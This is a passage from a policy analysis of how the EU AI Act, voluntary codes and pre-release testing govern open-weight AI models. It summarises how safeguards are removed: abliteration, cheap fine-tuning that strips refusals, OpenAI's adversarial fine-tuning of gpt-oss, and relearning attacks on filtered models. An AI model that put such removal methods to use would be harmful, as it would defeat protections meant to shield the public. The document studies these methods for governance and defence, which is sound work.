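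Other laws still apply to small modifications. The nudification ban has no compute threshold, so someone who turns a model into a working nudification app can violate the ban with an hour of fine-tuning. Williams and colleagues point out that EU data protection law applies when someone fine-tunes a model on personal data.

### Alternatives to the one-third rule

#### Testing what has changed

The most direct alternative is to examine how the modified model behaves. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) suggests that guidance could consider how much a model's behaviour has changed, or whether the modifier has adapted it for a high-risk use. *The regulation of fine-tuning* (Hacker and Holweg) proposes keeping a compute threshold and adding "consequence scanning", in which the modifier works out whether its changes have created new risks or worsened existing ones.

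Hacker and Holweg also want the original developer to test the base model under general conditions, and the modifier to test its own version in the setting where people will use it. If the modified version makes a mistake, anyone who has kept a copy of the base model can give it the same input and see whether it makes the same mistake. This is easier with open weights, because a hosted base model may become unavailable when its developer replaces it.

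The main objection is the burden of testing. The Belgian start-up can work out its compute in a few minutes, but a serious test for dangerous capabilities takes expertise that it probably lacks. It also would not know whether it was a provider until it had finished the work. Williams and colleagues note that modifiers range from individuals to large corporations and may know too little about the underlying model to identify its risks. Someone who removes safeguards to commit a crime will not test the modified model to help the regulator.

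A narrower rule could cover anyone who deliberately removes a systemic-risk model's safeguards and publishes the result, regardless of compute. This would address the most worrying of the modifications that take little compute and spare nearly everyone else. But it would also affect security researchers, who sometimes need a model that does not refuse, as Hugging Face's staff did after the attack in July. The rule would need an exception for them, and criminals could download any model the researchers published under that exception.

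#### Making the person who causes harm pay

Liability law could leave modifiers free to experiment but make them pay if something goes wrong. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were not negligent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that this liability now extends to makers of defective software and components. Hacker and Holweg argue that anyone who substantially modifies a general-purpose model should count as a manufacturer. They would use the same test for manufacturer and provider status, so a company would have both or neither.

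Using one test would simplify the law, but both sets of rules would then have the weaknesses of whichever test lawmakers chose. If they used compute alone, neither set would apply to the person who spent $1,400 removing a model's refusals.

Liability also depends on a victim who can identify the modifier, prove that the defect caused the harm and collect compensation. The directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so many hobbyists fall outside it. Proving the cause may be difficult when the original developer, two modifiers and an app maker all contributed. Teichmann describes a proposed AI Liability Directive that would have helped victims with this, but the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Compensation would come too late for a disaster on the scale the top tier is meant to prevent, and few modifiers could afford it.

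#### Keeping the original developer responsible

Lawmakers could instead require the original developer to reduce the risks of later modifications. Large developers are fewer, richer and easier to find than the people who modify their models, and they know more about how the models work. Williams and colleagues expect that these requirements for developers will be necessary. They recommend voluntary guidance for both developers and modifiers, and direct duties for modifiers only if modifiers can still raise risk to an unacceptable level.

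No developer can predict every modification, and Williams and colleagues warn that strict rules could make developers too restrictive. The developer of a hosted model might respond by refusing certain fine-tuning requests. The publisher of an open model cannot do that, so its main options are to make the weights harder to misuse or to withhold them.

It would be unfair to hold a developer responsible for everything that strangers do with a model's weights, but the developer can remove the model's refusals itself before release and test what the model can then do. This is still the most promising approach to cheap modifications of the most capable models. If the result is too dangerous, the developer can withhold the weights, since no one else has a copy yet.

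## What voluntary codes commit developers to, and who signs

Developers have made many of their promises about testing and withholding models in voluntary codes. A provider that ignores the EU's Code still has legal duties under the AI Act and may face fines. The other codes are not tied to a law, so a company that breaks one may get bad publicity but usually faces no legal penalty.

### The proposal to rely on codes alone

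France, Germany and Italy wanted the EU to adopt codes of conduct instead of binding rules for models, but the EU did not accept this. In a joint paper of November 2023, they argued that the risks came from the uses of AI rather than from the technology itself, and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would have published model cards, short documents describing what a model can do and where it fails. There would have been no penalties at first, but the governments left room to add some if developers kept breaking the code.

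Under this plan, Mistral could have published weights without taking on any legal duties for the model itself. A company that used those weights in a hiring tool would still have had to meet the high-risk rules, even if a fault in the tool came from training that only Mistral could examine. Opponents objected that this put the burden on the companies least able to fix a model.

The proposal failed mainly because the three governments could not pass the Act without the European Parliament, whose negotiators insisted on binding duties for the most capable models. The December compromise kept binding duties but let providers use a code of practice to show compliance, so the code the three governments wanted became a supplement to the law.

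### The Code's three chapters

The Transparency chapter turns the Act's documentation duties into a standard form. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a signatory must complete the form before putting a model on the EU market and keep it for at least ten years. If a company that builds on the model asks for information, the signatory normally has 14 days to supply it. The chapter does not apply to open-source models below the top tier, in line with the Act's exemption.

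The Copyright chapter applies to both open and closed models. Signatories promise that the crawlers they use to collect web pages for training will not bypass paywalls and will obey robots.txt, a file in which a website states what crawlers may take. They must also give rights holders a way to complain. Most of these promises concern how the developer gathers data, so publishing the weights does not weaken them. Signatories must also take technical steps against output that infringes copyright and prohibit infringing uses in their terms or documentation. A developer that publishes weights can include that prohibition in the documentation but cannot see whether users obey it.

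The Safety and Security chapter requires providers of systemic-risk models to write a framework stating how they will assess risks and what level of risk they will accept. They must also report to the AI Office on each model before release, and may release it only if they judge its risks acceptable. The chapter therefore allows providers to publish weights, but makes the decision depend on an assessment that the AI Office can read. Signatories must also protect the weights from theft until they publish them or retire the model.

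### What signing changes

The Commission and the AI Board, where the member states are represented, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance. Under the Commission's guidelines, supervision of signatories focuses on whether they follow the Code, and the Commission may take their commitments into account when setting a fine. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as PPC Land reports. Courts make the final decision on whether a provider has obeyed the law, even if it has signed the Code. Signatories must also still meet any legal duties that the Code covers badly.

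A provider that does not sign must show by "alternative adequate means" that it complies. The guidelines suggest a gap analysis, in which the provider compares its measures with those in the Code and explains the differences. The provider should also expect more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how it works.

The AI Office can download an open-weight model and test it without asking the provider for access. But it still needs the provider's records to learn what the provider knew about the model's risks before release.

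### Who has signed the Code

About 26 companies were among the first to sign (Kroet, 2025). The European Commission now lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, along with smaller developers such as Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs and Pleias. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

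Several signatories publish open models, including Mistral, Amazon and Google. Meta and Reflection AI have not signed, and neither have any of the main Chinese developers: DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu, which makes the GLM models.

Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also argued that it would "throttle" the development of advanced models in Europe and hold back European companies that wanted to build on them. He pointed to a letter in which more than 40 large European businesses had asked the EU to delay its rules.

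Kaplan did not say in his statement which measures he thought excessive, so his complaint is hard to assess. According to MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025), the Commission had already clarified that signatories could opt out of specific chapters, so a company that objected to one chapter could still have signed the others. The European Commission does list Meta as a signatory of a separate code under the AI Act on marking AI-generated content, which preceded the marking duties of August 2026.

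DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have less reason than Meta to care about the Code's benefits. A smoother relationship with the Commission helps a company with European offices and customers, but it does very little for a Chinese start-up that uploads its weights and has no staff in Europe.

### The free-standing codes

Governments have also obtained promises from developers without a law behind them. The table sets out five codes by what they contain on weights.

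| Code | Who accepted it | What it contains on weights |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 7 companies at first, 16 by July 2024 | Protection of proprietary and unreleased weights |
| G7 Hiroshima code of conduct, October 2023 | G7 governments endorsed it and invited developers to follow it | Security measures, which may include securing weights |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies at first, 20 later | Protection of unreleased weights; no deployment if risks stay above the company's own limits |
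| Chinese AI Safety Commitments, December 2024 | 17 Chinese companies at first | No promise to withhold weights |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | 6 countries and 10 companies on the first day | Concern about removed safeguards; support for the benefits of open-weight development |

#### The White House commitments

The Biden administration announced eight commitments on 21 July 2023. The first signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised, among other things, to have people attack their models to find weaknesses, to share information about dangerous capabilities and to report publicly on what their models could and could not do.

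The commitment on weights is essentially about theft. Companies agreed to treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). They would limit access to staff who needed it and watch for insiders who might leak the files. If a thief posted the weights online, the public would have the same access as if the developer had published them. But the commitments don't address when a developer should choose to publish, so Meta could sign and keep releasing open models.

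The commitments also left out some open models. In July they applied only to models more powerful overall than the industry's best at the time, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. Meta had released the weights of Llama 2 three days before the announcement, but the commitments would not have covered it even if it had come out later, because it was weaker than GPT-4. When eight more companies joined in September, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model. A small developer's next model could then be covered even if it was much weaker than the industry's best.

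#### How well companies kept those promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores all 16 signatories, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. The researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 indicators that use words from the commitments, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company got one point for each indicator its own public documents showed it met, and none otherwise. The researchers searched for documents by hand and with an AI search tool, and counted only what companies had disclosed by the end of 2024.

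The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), and Apple scored lowest, with four (13%). The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of large AI developers, took the top six places. Companies that had signed early also tended to score higher.

Companies did worst on protecting weights, averaging 17% across three indicators. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned any points. The other 11 companies scored zero, including Meta, Cohere, Nvidia and Stability AI, which have all published models.

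A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company protects its weights, not that the company left them unprotected. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements private. Some signatories hardly develop models, so they have few weights to protect. A high score does not show that the commitments changed a company's behavior, because the company may have been doing the same things before it signed.

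Even so, the low scores reveal a problem with the commitments. The White House set up no system for checking whether companies kept them, so outsiders might not be able to tell a careful company from a careless one. Wang and colleagues recommend more precise commitments, written for companies with a particular role in the supply chain, and public reports on what each signatory has done, for example six months after signing. A commitment for publishers of weights could require them to state what they tested before release, and outsiders could then partly check those statements by testing the model themselves.

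#### The Hiroshima and Seoul codes

The G7's code of conduct came out of the Hiroshima Process, which Japan started during its 2023 presidency of the group. It has 11 recommended actions, from assessing risks before release to dealing with misuse afterwards. Its security advice mentions securing model weights, but the code leaves open whether developers should publish them. Companies do not formally sign the code. Since February 2025 they have been able to use a questionnaire to report how they apply it. The questionnaire is run by the OECD, an international organisation of mostly rich countries, and about 20 organisations completed it in the first round. These reports give readers more to check than the White House commitments did, but each company describes its own conduct.

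The Seoul commitments go further, because they cover the decision to release a model. Each company promised to define the level of severe risk it would consider intolerable, explain how it would keep its models below that level, and "in the extreme" not develop or deploy a model if it could not do so. Signatories were to set this out in a published safety framework by the AI summit in Paris in February 2025.

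For an open developer, this promise can mean withholding the weights. Under its February 2025 framework, Meta would keep a "high" risk model inside the company until it had reduced the risk, and would stop work on a "critical" one. The weakness is that each company sets its own limits, so two developers could keep their promises while reaching opposite decisions about publishing equally dangerous models.

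In 2025, the evaluation group METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks among the 20 that had made the Seoul commitments by then. Mistral and Zhipu, two signatories best known for open models, were not among the 12. The promise to publish a framework is easier to check than the promise to guard weights, because a missing framework is easy to spot. It is much harder to find out whether a company follows its framework.

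#### The Chinese commitments

The Chinese commitments of December 2024 came from an industry body, the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. The first 17 signatories included Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, and be more open about what their models can do.

Chinese developers therefore make safety promises, and some resemble those of Western companies. But the commitments include no equivalent of the Seoul promise to hold back a model that is too dangerous, and DeepSeek and Alibaba have continued to publish weights since signing. China's binding rules probably affect its companies' behaviour more than the commitments do.

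#### Two agreements in autumn 2026

On 29 September 2026, the heads of several American AI companies signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with President Trump at the White House. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. They agreed to strengthen their internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them, and have a board committee review the results. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, note that the companies were already doing some of this or had already promised it.

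An auditor could be useful for open models if the audit covers the decision to publish, because the company's board would then hear about weak testing before the weights were released. But the agreement has no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA would deal with people who misused AI. Duball points out that Trump did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which handles consumer protection. It could be the most relevant agency if a company broke its promise, because it can act against companies that deceive the public.

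Meta joined this agreement after refusing the EU's Code. Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) contrasts the pledge, which has no legal force, with EU fines of up to 3% of turnover. This difference may help explain Meta's choices, but fear of fines cannot be the whole explanation, because Meta faces them whether or not it signs the Code.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first signatories as six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia). The declaration stayed open to others. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*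 (2026), dated a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but no longer lists Sakana AI.

The Paris Call explicitly addresses open-weight models. Developers who sign it acknowledge the risk of people removing safeguards, "including abliteration", and the importance of dealing with that risk while preserving the benefits of open-weight development. Abliteration means finding the internal pattern that makes a model refuse requests and editing the weights to suppress it. This needs little or no further training, so the person who does it would almost never become a provider under the EU's one-third rule.

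Acknowledging this risk does not commit a developer to any action. The declaration does not require signatories to test how easily others can strip a model's safeguards, or to withhold a model that fails such a test. The signatories' most concrete promise is to build mechanisms for shutting a model down, but this covers only operations "within their control". Mistral could therefore keep the promise by switching off its hosted version of Large 4, even if every downloaded copy kept running.

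The governments and companies also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository for them. This could help users of open models most, since a small company choosing which model to download rarely has the means to test them all. But the declaration sets no deadline for the repository or any other commitment.

The declaration also sets no common limits on risk. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it is too weak. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussion.

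### Why codes bind open developers unevenly

The developers of the best open models have signed few of the international codes. Moonshot AI, whose Kimi K3.1 Pro led most of the public benchmarks in Amazon's comparison, signed neither the EU's Code nor the Paris Call. Hedlin named four Chinese models in September, and Zhipu is the only one of their developers that made the Seoul commitments.

Size is one reason some developers sign voluntary codes and others don't. Large companies have lawyers who can study a code and safety teams that can carry it out, and governments invite them to the meetings where the commitments are made. Small developers may not learn what a code contains. According to the law firm King & Spalding, an American executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary arrangement for the government to test advanced models up to 30 days before release. In August the White House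 discussed the details with the largest developers but decided not to make them public (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). A start-up outside that group that wanted to comply would not know what the rules were.

Many people who change and share open models do not belong to any organisation that could sign a code. Someone who publishes an abliterated model under a pseudonym will not send the AI Office a form to sign up. A code could affect that person only indirectly, through the developer who released the original model or the website that hosts the modified files.

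A developer that hasn't signed a voluntary code weakens it more by publishing a model's weights than by running the model as a hosted service. Suppose 20 developers can build a model that would help criminals break into hospital networks, and 19 promise not to release it without strong safeguards. If the last one offers the model as a hosted service, its government can press it to add safeguards later, and other countries can try to block the service. If it publishes the weights, anyone can keep a copy, so criminals can get the capability even if the other 19 keep their promises.

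Signatories may then question why they should hold back, since under the marginal-risk test each can argue that releasing a similar model adds little risk beyond what is already available. In April 2025, OpenAI added a similar provision to its safety framework, reserving the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The provision has conditions, but it shows how one developer's release could weaken other developers' commitments.

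Restraint by the signatories still helps when they have the most capable models. If the last developer takes eight months to catch up, hospitals have eight months to repair their networks. The benefit depends on somebody using that time, and it shrinks as open models get closer to the best closed ones.

### From promises to laws

Supporters of voluntary codes reply that the promises are a first step. Several people told Transformer, for its article *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, that codes are faster and more flexible than legislation and let policymakers see prototypes of a policy in action. The 2023 White House commitments were meant to last only until regulation covered the same issues. The September 2026 agreement also leaves open the possibility of turning its steps into law.

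There is good evidence for this argument. The Seoul signatories promised to publish safety frameworks, and California's SB 53 now requires large developers to do so. Companies that had already written a framework knew roughly what the law would involve, and legislators could see that the requirement was feasible. Even the three governments' defeat in 2023 fits the argument, since the EU kept the idea of a code and backed it with legal duties.

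But commitments can stay voluntary for a long time. Duball describes the September agreement as a stopgap while Trump opposes federal legislation and Congress is deadlocked. Governments can also reverse the move from voluntary commitment to law, as Trump did when he revoked Biden's executive order on AI.

Laws based on voluntary codes can also have the same gaps. California requires large developers to describe how they protect *unreleased* weights from theft, much as the White House commitments did in 2023. This makes sense for a company that wants to keep its model private, but the rule no longer applies once a company deliberately publishes the weights. The Paris Call does at least raise the removal of safeguards. To turn that into a rule, lawmakers would have to decide for themselves what a developer must test before publishing and which results should stop the release, because the declaration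 has no wording they could use on either point.

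## Testing and safeguards before weights are published

The Code's Safety and Security chapter is more specific than any of the free-standing codes about what a developer must do before release. The same steps apply to hosted and open-weight models, but a developer that hosts its model can correct a mistake after release.

Suppose a European developer that has signed the Code is about to finish training a systemic-risk model and plans to publish the weights.

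### Identifying the risks

The developer must approve its safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission of the model, and at least two weeks before release, according to the text the Future of Life Institute reproduces. The developer then lists the risks the model could pose. Every signatory must consider four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; manipulation of large groups or powerful people; and humans losing control of the model. The developer also looks for other risks, such as threats to public health, and writes scenarios for how each one could come about.

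Appendix 1.3.3 of the chapter lists factors besides a model's abilities that can create risk, including its "release and distribution strategies", how easily someone could remove its safeguards, how many people use it, and whether attackers or defenders gain more from it. The developer therefore has to treat its plan to publish the weights as a possible source of risk.

A developer assessing a model before publishing its weights has to assume that nobody will intervene to stop misuse. A criminal who wants help breaking into a hospital's network could download a copy, remove the safeguards and work on his own machines for months.

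### Testing the model as an attacker would use it

Next, the developer tests the model. Appendix 3 requires the developer to draw out the model's full abilities, for example with better prompts, extra tools or fine-tuning, and to match the skill of the attackers in its scenarios. Most attackers can only send prompts to a hosted model, but anyone with enough expertise and chips can retrain an open one, so the developer of an open model has to include retraining in its tests.

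The Code counts versions with few or no safeguards as part of the model, so testing only the version that refuses harmful requests is not enough. The developer's report must also compare the model's risks with safeguards in place to its risks when testers have drawn out its full capabilities.

The chapter suggests that testers need at least 20 business days for most risks. Mistral's three-week preview of Large 4 allowed only 15, though the company may have started testing earlier.

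Independent outside testers must normally evaluate the model as well. The developer can proceed without them if it searched early and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. Many outsiders will test an open-weight model once they can download it, but their results will come too late to affect the decision to publish.

### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

Under Measure 4.1, the developer sets its own risk tiers, separate from those in the AI Act, for each of the four compulsory risks. The developer must define these tiers by what the model can do, make them measurable, and include at least one the model has not reached. For cyberattacks, a developer might put a model that can explain known attacks in the lowest tier, one that can help a novice break into a small company's network in the next, and one that can break in without human help in the highest.

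The developer must then add a safety margin, because its tests may have missed something, the model may become more capable later, and people may bypass the safeguards. All of these uncertainties are greater for an open-weight model, because other people can improve it with training methods not yet invented and the developer cannot add a new filter in response. The margin should therefore be wider than for a hosted model with the same test results, although the Code does not specify by how much.

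Companies choose their own limits under the Code, as they do under the Seoul commitments, but the Code makes them justify their risk tiers to the AI Office. Özcan and colleagues found no widely adopted standard for deciding when to publish weights.

Measure 4.2 allows a developer to proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise, the developer must do whatever is necessary to make them acceptable, which can mean tightening the licence, keeping the model off the market, or withdrawing or recalling it. It must then add safeguards and repeat the assessment. A developer that hosts its model can use all of these options. If it wants to publish the weights, only withholding them works reliably, because nobody can recall published files and criminals will ignore the licence. It could still offer the model as a hosted service, where the same abilities may pose an acceptable risk.

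### Choosing safeguards that suit the release

Measure 5.1 requires safeguards that are robust against attempts to defeat them, including by fine-tuning. How robust they must be depends on how the developer plans to release the model. The measure is probably the most important in the chapter for open-weight models, because further training can remove many of the safeguards that developers build into a model. A developer that relies on trained refusals could therefore meet the standard for a hosted service, where other defences support them, but not for a downloadable model.

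Of the safeguards the measure lists, monitoring and vetting users suit only hosted models, while filtering the training data also affects downloaded copies. The developer can also publish tools that help others reduce the risk, such as a filter for companies that host the model, but nobody has to use them.

A developer can also withhold the weights at first. Moonshot AI put Kimi K3 on its own service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, before the weights were due, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reported in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting to attack computer systems in their tests.

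The delay gave two governments time to learn about the model before anyone could download it. But the testers could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. Moonshot, which has not signed the Code, was also free to ignore the findings. It later published the weights. A preview is a useful safeguard only if the developer is willing to cancel or postpone the release.

### Reporting to the AI Office

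The developer explains all this in a Model Report. The developer must say why the risks are acceptable, describe the safety margins, and state the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. The report must also include the test results, with at least five random samples of the model's work from each relevant test, so that officials can judge the results themselves.

The AI Office must have access to the report by the time the model goes on the market, so a developer can send the report and publish the weights on the same day. A developer that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith can send the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version at once. The interim version must include the reasons for going ahead with the release, but not the full test results.

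Accepting the full report after release is reasonable when the developer hosts the model, because officials who find a problem can still ask for stronger filters. With an open-weight model, they might not see the test results until three weeks after the weights became public. The Code would work better if it required the full report some weeks before a developer published the weights of a systemic-risk model. This would delay the developer, but a staged release already involves a wait.

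### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, called gpt-oss, after testing what an attacker could turn the larger one into. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that developers of earlier open models had estimated harm by reporting how often the released version refused unsafe requests, even though a determined attacker would use a modified version instead.

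The researchers assumed an attacker who had technical skill, good training software and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They then took the attacker's role and used OpenAI's own training methods to make a version of gpt-oss that almost never refused requests. They also trained other versions to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking. OpenAI has not released any of these versions.

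They compared the results with those of a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse requests, and with those of three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" capability level, which a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

Test results can depend on which version of a model is tested. On a set of biology questions that required long written answers, the public version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified version scored higher than human experts. On other tests, such as finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, the modified version scored well below the experts.

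The modified model did worse than o3 on three of the four biology tests that OpenAI ran itself, and one point better on the fourth. On four more tests, run with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, it was about level with o3 on average and about three to five points ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 with a web browser. It stayed below o3 in hacking, where o3 was far from the High level.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the High level in either field, even after this training. OpenAI also examined whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology, and found that another open-weight model already scored as well or nearly as well on most of the tests. These findings contributed to the decision to publish.

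OpenAI was judging its own product against its own threshold, so the conclusion deserves some caution. However, the comparison has a flaw that works against the company, because the researchers did not give the rival open models the same extra training. They probably underestimated what an attacker could do with those models and overstated the lead of gpt-oss.

The bigger limitation is that the result will become outdated. The tests show what a skilled team could do with gpt-oss in the summer of 2025. Someone who downloaded the weights then can apply the training methods of 2027 to them, and OpenAI cannot withdraw those weights if a later test gives a worse result.

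This kind of test is close to what Appendix 3 of the Code requires for an open release. Few developers could repeat it as thoroughly, because few have OpenAI's training methods or staff. The Code requires a developer to match the relevant attackers, which is easier than matching OpenAI, and smaller companies can ask the AI Office for help with external testing. But a small company that publishes a systemic-risk model may still face attackers who are better at fine-tuning than its own engineers, so it would need a wider safety margin.

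### Removing dangerous material from the training data

If a model never learns something dangerous, an attacker has to teach it to the model, which is harder than persuading the model to reveal what it knows. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea by training several language models from scratch, some with and some without material on biology that could help someone make a weapon. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens.

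The researchers filtered the training data in two stages. A program first searched each document for terms from a list, such as "pathogen". More than 90% contained too few of these terms to need a closer look. A small language model then checked whether the rest were actually about the unwanted topics. The filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training. In a stricter version, they skipped the second stage and removed every document the word search had flagged, about 8% of the main training data.

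The researchers measured the effect with multiple-choice questions about subjects such as virology, a harmless stand-in for knowledge about weapons. The filtered models did badly on these questions but as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. After 10,000 training steps, the filtered models still showed substantial resistance to relearning it. Safeguards that developers add after the main training have usually failed within a few hundred steps.

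That is a big improvement on other safeguards, but the attack was still cheap. Training a model of this size on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP by the 6 × N × D formula. That costs less than $20 at $2 an hour for a chip, though the attacker would also have to find the text. OpenAI's researchers assumed an attacker with at least a million dollars. The models in the study were also small and fairly weak, so it is uncertain how well filtering would protect a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

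Filtering also did not stop the models from using dangerous information that someone supplied along with the question, for instance through a search tool. The researchers reduced this problem by adding a second safeguard, which disrupts how the model processes harmful topics. None of the defences they tried withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied documents.

OpenAI had less success with a milder form of filtering. It removed some harmful material from the training data of gpt-oss and used only about half of several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues expected the model to do worse in biology than o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained on the full datasets, but found no clear difference. The two studies do not necessarily conflict, because a large model can probably learn the same facts from half the documents, whereas the models in *Deep Ignorance*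 saw hardly any documents on the subject.

Filtering is most promising for knowledge that ordinary users can do without. Few customers would notice if a model knew less about making biological viruses spread more easily. Hacking is harder to filter out because it relies on the same programming skills that make a model useful to software companies.

Developers also have to filter training data before they know how dangerous the model is. If the final tests show that the model contains too much knowledge of biology, the developer can add a refusal in a few days, but removing the material means training the model again from the start. A developer that intends to publish its weights therefore has to consider filtering when it collects its data, possibly a year before the pre-release risk assessment that the Code requires.

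#### An attempt to limit hacking ability

AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported on 24 October that Moonshot AI had reduced the offensive cyber capabilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it planned to publish within days.

The published model was still very good at hacking. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the model matched Claude Mythos 5, a closed model that Anthropic had released in June, on three simulated computer networks. No open-weight model had reached that level before. The reduction may have made a real difference, but outsiders could not measure it without testing the model as it was before the change. If Moonshot had signed the Code, it would have had to describe its safeguards and their limits to the AI Office.

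### Marginal risk

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues did much to establish marginal risk as the usual test for open releases in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They wanted researchers who ask whether a model could help an attacker to also compare it with closed models, web searches and other tools.

Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for assessing the risk that open models add. An analyst names a specific threat, estimates how serious it is without open models, and looks at the existing defences. The analyst then gathers evidence of how much open models add to the threat, considers how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues found that most of the earlier studies they reviewed had left out some of these steps.

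The researchers saw little added risk from using open models to search automatically for software flaws, partly because defenders could use the same tools. They saw much more risk in fake nude images, where open image generators had made abuse far easier and victims had few defences. They based their view of hacking on the models of the time, which could do much less than those of 2026.

In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Department of Commerce, published a report that President Biden had ordered. The NTIA compared the risks and benefits of publishing the weights of powerful models with those of closed models and existing technology. It concluded that the evidence did not then justify restricting open weights. It did not rule out later restrictions, and recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence and be ready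 to act if the risks grew.

This was a sensible conclusion for 2024, but relying on it requires someone to keep measuring the risk. A finding that open models add little risk can become wrong within months if the next model is much more capable.

### Where the Code relies on comparison

The Code's main test requires a signatory to decide whether its model's risks are acceptable, and showing that a competitor has already released a similar model is not enough to pass. The Code does, however, use comparisons with other models to reduce some duties.

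Commitment 6 requires developers to protect their weights from theft, but it does not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one downloadable model. A thief would gain little from stealing such a model, since a better one is free. Each strong open release therefore frees some closed developers from this duty, although most will still protect their weights for commercial reasons.

The wording leaves open what "inferior" means. A model could be worse than Kimi K3.1 Pro at programming and general reasoning but better at designing proteins. If the developer compared only overall scores, it could stop protecting a model that a thief would want for its ability to design proteins. A safer reading would require the model to be inferior in every ability that matters for systemic risk.

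Appendix 2 covers models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. A new model qualifies only if the developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm and it scores no higher than the reference model on tests of general and dangerous abilities, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. The developer must still assess a qualifying model, but need not bring in independent testers or publish a summary of its Model Report.

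A reference model must either have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 or have gone through the Code's full assessment, with a report to the AI Office. Moonshot has not signed the Code, so a signatory could not normally use its Kimi K3.1 Pro as a reference to avoid independent testing. The signatory could still use the same model to avoid the security duties, because Commitment 6 accepts any downloadable model for comparison.

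The developer must also know the reference model well. The Code assumes this if the developer made the model itself or has all the information needed to assess it fully, including the weights. Downloading a rival's weights helps, but may not be enough if the rival has disclosed little about the model's training or safeguards.

A hosted model is usually a poor reference for an open one. Suppose a developer has safely run a model on its own service for a year and wants to publish a slightly weaker version. That version would pass the comparison of test scores, but publication would let attackers remove the safeguards and use the model without supervision, which is a materially different way to cause harm. The appendix does not spell this out, and it would help if the AI Office confirmed it.

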